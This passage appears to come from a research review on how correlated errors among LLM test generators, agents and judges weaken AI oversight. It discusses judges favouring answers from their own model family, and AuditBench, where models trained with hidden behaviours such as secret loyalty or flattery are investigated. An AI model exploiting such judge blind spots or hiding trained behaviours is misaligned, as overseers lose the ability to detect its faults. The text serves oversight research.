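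Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models give the same answer, and c_exp is the probability expected if they had the same accuracies but erred independently. κ is zero when the models agree only as often as they would if their errors were independent. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions did not seem to explain this.

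Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With n judges, the effective number of independent judges is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so these three count as about 1.4. Across all six leading models tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between judges from different developers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open-weight one (a model anyone can download), it was only 0.07.

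Adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but this greater independence did not always make the verdicts more accurate. On one set of answers, a majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, while a vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time. On a set about safety, all eleven scored 71.3% and the three scored 68.0%.

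Models also make similar errors in numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors when they estimated unfamiliar quantities, with no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These forecasting correlations probably overstate the problem, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

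### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge that shares an agent's mistake will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that this led judges to overrate models that were less accurate than the judges themselves, especially models from the same developer. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

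In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated this preference from answer quality by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. In all four open-weight model families they tested, answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, and controlling for this removed 61% of the effect. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55% of comparisons, so order is also a concern for testers.

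Hiding the agent's identity from the judge would probably not help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that concealing model names removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own answers. It also cites earlier work in which this preference persisted under fully objective grading rules.

### The missing direct test

These studies measure answers to questions, whereas a scenario generator has to come up with the hazard itself. A model might never propose a stale price but handle one well when it appears. Jiang and colleagues found that different models give similar answers to open-ended questions, which suggests that scenarios from different developers' generators will overlap. This does not show that agents mishandle the hazards those generators omit. No published study seems to have compared a generator's omissions with the errors of related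 agents and judges.

The closest experiments come from software testing. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) asked five models to write tests for faulty programs that language models had produced. The tests caught 25% of the faults when the model saw only the task description, but 14% when it wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code. The same models wrote the tests both times, so the difference came from what they had seen. A scenario generator should probably work from a description of what the market is supposed to do before it reads how the agents behave.

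*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) compared models from different developers more directly. A program planted small faults in Python code, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote tests to catch them. Then either the same model or GPT-5.6 Terra tried to catch the faults those tests missed. Another program checked the results, so no model judged another. Claude caught 78% of the remaining faults on average, and GPT caught about 18 percentage points more, with a 95% interval of 4 to 35 points.

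This modestly supports using a second developer. One of the 20 repetitions accounted for much of the gap, and some of the rest arose because the testing software cut off long replies. An earlier analysis found an overwhelming difference between the two models, but almost all of it was due to cut-off replies. Anyone who compares generators should check that the software treats them equally.

A tester could run the missing experiment on the invented market. People would list 100 hazards from incident records and a table of control actions. For each hazard, the tester would record whether a generator proposes it unprompted, whether the agents mishandle it in a hand-written scenario, and whether a judge notices the failure in a fixed transcript. If the generator and the agents each erred on 30 hazards, they would both err on about nine of the same hazards by chance, give or take four. A correlation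 of 0.5 between their errors would raise that overlap to 19 or 20, so 100 hazards would be enough to reveal it. Comparing developers would take far more hazards, because correlations of 0.5 and 0.4 differ by only about two shared errors in 100 hazards.

### Does a related generator know the agents better?

A related model may also have an advantage, because it can guess which messages would mislead a model like itself. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, found that an agent was better than a separate copy of the same model at explaining why a test had not made it fail, but worse at writing the next test. The agent explained better because it had access to its own run, so the result is not evidence that a shared model family helps. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a generator built on a Qwen model exposed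 more failures in a Gemma agent than a generator built on the agent's own Gemma model.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. In its loop, one model writes tests, a target responds and a judge's verdicts influence later tests. With Kimi K2.6 as the target, the researchers ran every combination of seven test writers and seven judges once. The table shows the average failure rate for each model in each role.

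| Model | As test writer | As judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 28.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.3% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 28.0% |

Kimi ranked fourth at finding its own failures, so any advantage it had from testing itself mattered less than GPT-5.5's skill at writing tests. As a judge, Kimi recorded the second-highest failure rate, so there is no sign that it graded itself leniently. The choice of test writer explained 74% of the variation between runs, while the choice of judge explained only 6%.

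Zhang, Lv and colleagues conclude that a model that writes effective tests is not necessarily a reliable judge. Gemini, for example, wrote the least productive tests but, as a judge, recorded almost as many failures as GPT-5.5 did. But the failure rates do not show which judge was right. When GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, the failure rate was 28% with Claude as judge and 77% with Gemini, but the tests also differed because each verdict affected the tests that followed.

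Six other models reviewed all 282 verdicts from a run in which Kimi served as generator, agents and judge, and agreed with 98.9% of them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the reviewers saw Kimi's verdicts during the audit and, as the researchers acknowledge, may share Kimi's assumptions. Reviewing verdicts also cannot reveal hazards that Kimi never tested.

### Reducing the overlap

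Using generators from several developers can help, and Gupta and colleagues found that different models left different gaps when they wrote test questions. But the benefit is limited if the models share blind spots. Suppose each generator misses 30% of hazards, and that all models err alike on half of the hazards and independently on the other half. Two generators would then miss 19.5% of hazards and five would miss 15.1%, and adding more could not reduce the share below 15%.

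Varying the form of the task may also help. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications. Two incorrect specifications were wrong in the same way 25% of the time when they used the same formal language and 22% when they used different ones. On a second set of tasks, the figures were 10% and 6%. A market tester could similarly have one generator work from a prose description and another from a table of control actions.

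Human ideas and real incidents can add hazards that no model proposes. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that model-written tests missed faults in human-written code much more often than faults in model-written code. But people share some of the models' blind spots. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi and Luo (2026) analysed 14,320 model-written tests and found that they neglected unusual values and exceptional situations, much as human-written tests do.

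Ordinary programs used as judges do not favour any model family, and in the calculation above they help most when the generator is also unrelated to the agents. But a program detects only what it was written to detect. If a model writes the program, a person or a model from another family should check it, much as models from different developers reviewed one another's simulations in ROGUE-AI.

### Planting faults to measure what the tests miss

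If a run of tests finds nothing, the agents may be safe or the tests may be poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about human testers, whose findings depend on who is on the team and what instructions they get. A tester can tell the difference by planting known faults and counting how many the generator and judge expose.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an investigating model could identify hidden behaviours in 56 models. Each had been trained to have one of 14 such behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The investigator questioned each model without knowing what to look for, then made ten guesses. The guesses included the correct behaviour in 35.5% of runs when the investigator used ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

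Giving the investigator summaries of Petri's conversations lowered its overall success rate to 30.9%, but the effect varied by behaviour. It identified models that deferred too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Petri's standard instructions at the time focused on high-stakes sabotage, which may explain some of the misses. Combining methods with different gaps could find more than using only the method with the best average.

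In the invented market, a tester might plant 20 faults, such as a payment agent that ignores delivery notes. If the tests expose 13, the estimated miss rate is 35%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 59%. This estimate applies to the agents' natural faults only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones. In *AuditBench*, success in finding a planted behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had trained it into the model. The planted faults should come from people, incident records or mechanical rules, because a model related to the generator would probably invent faults that the generator finds easily.

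The tester can also see whether the generator or the judge missed each fault. The generator missed it if no scenario triggers it, and the judge missed it if a scenario triggers it but the run passes. Some faults should lie between agents rather than inside one, such as an order system that accepts repeated orders. Otherwise the miss rate will barely reflect failures that only a group of agents can produce.
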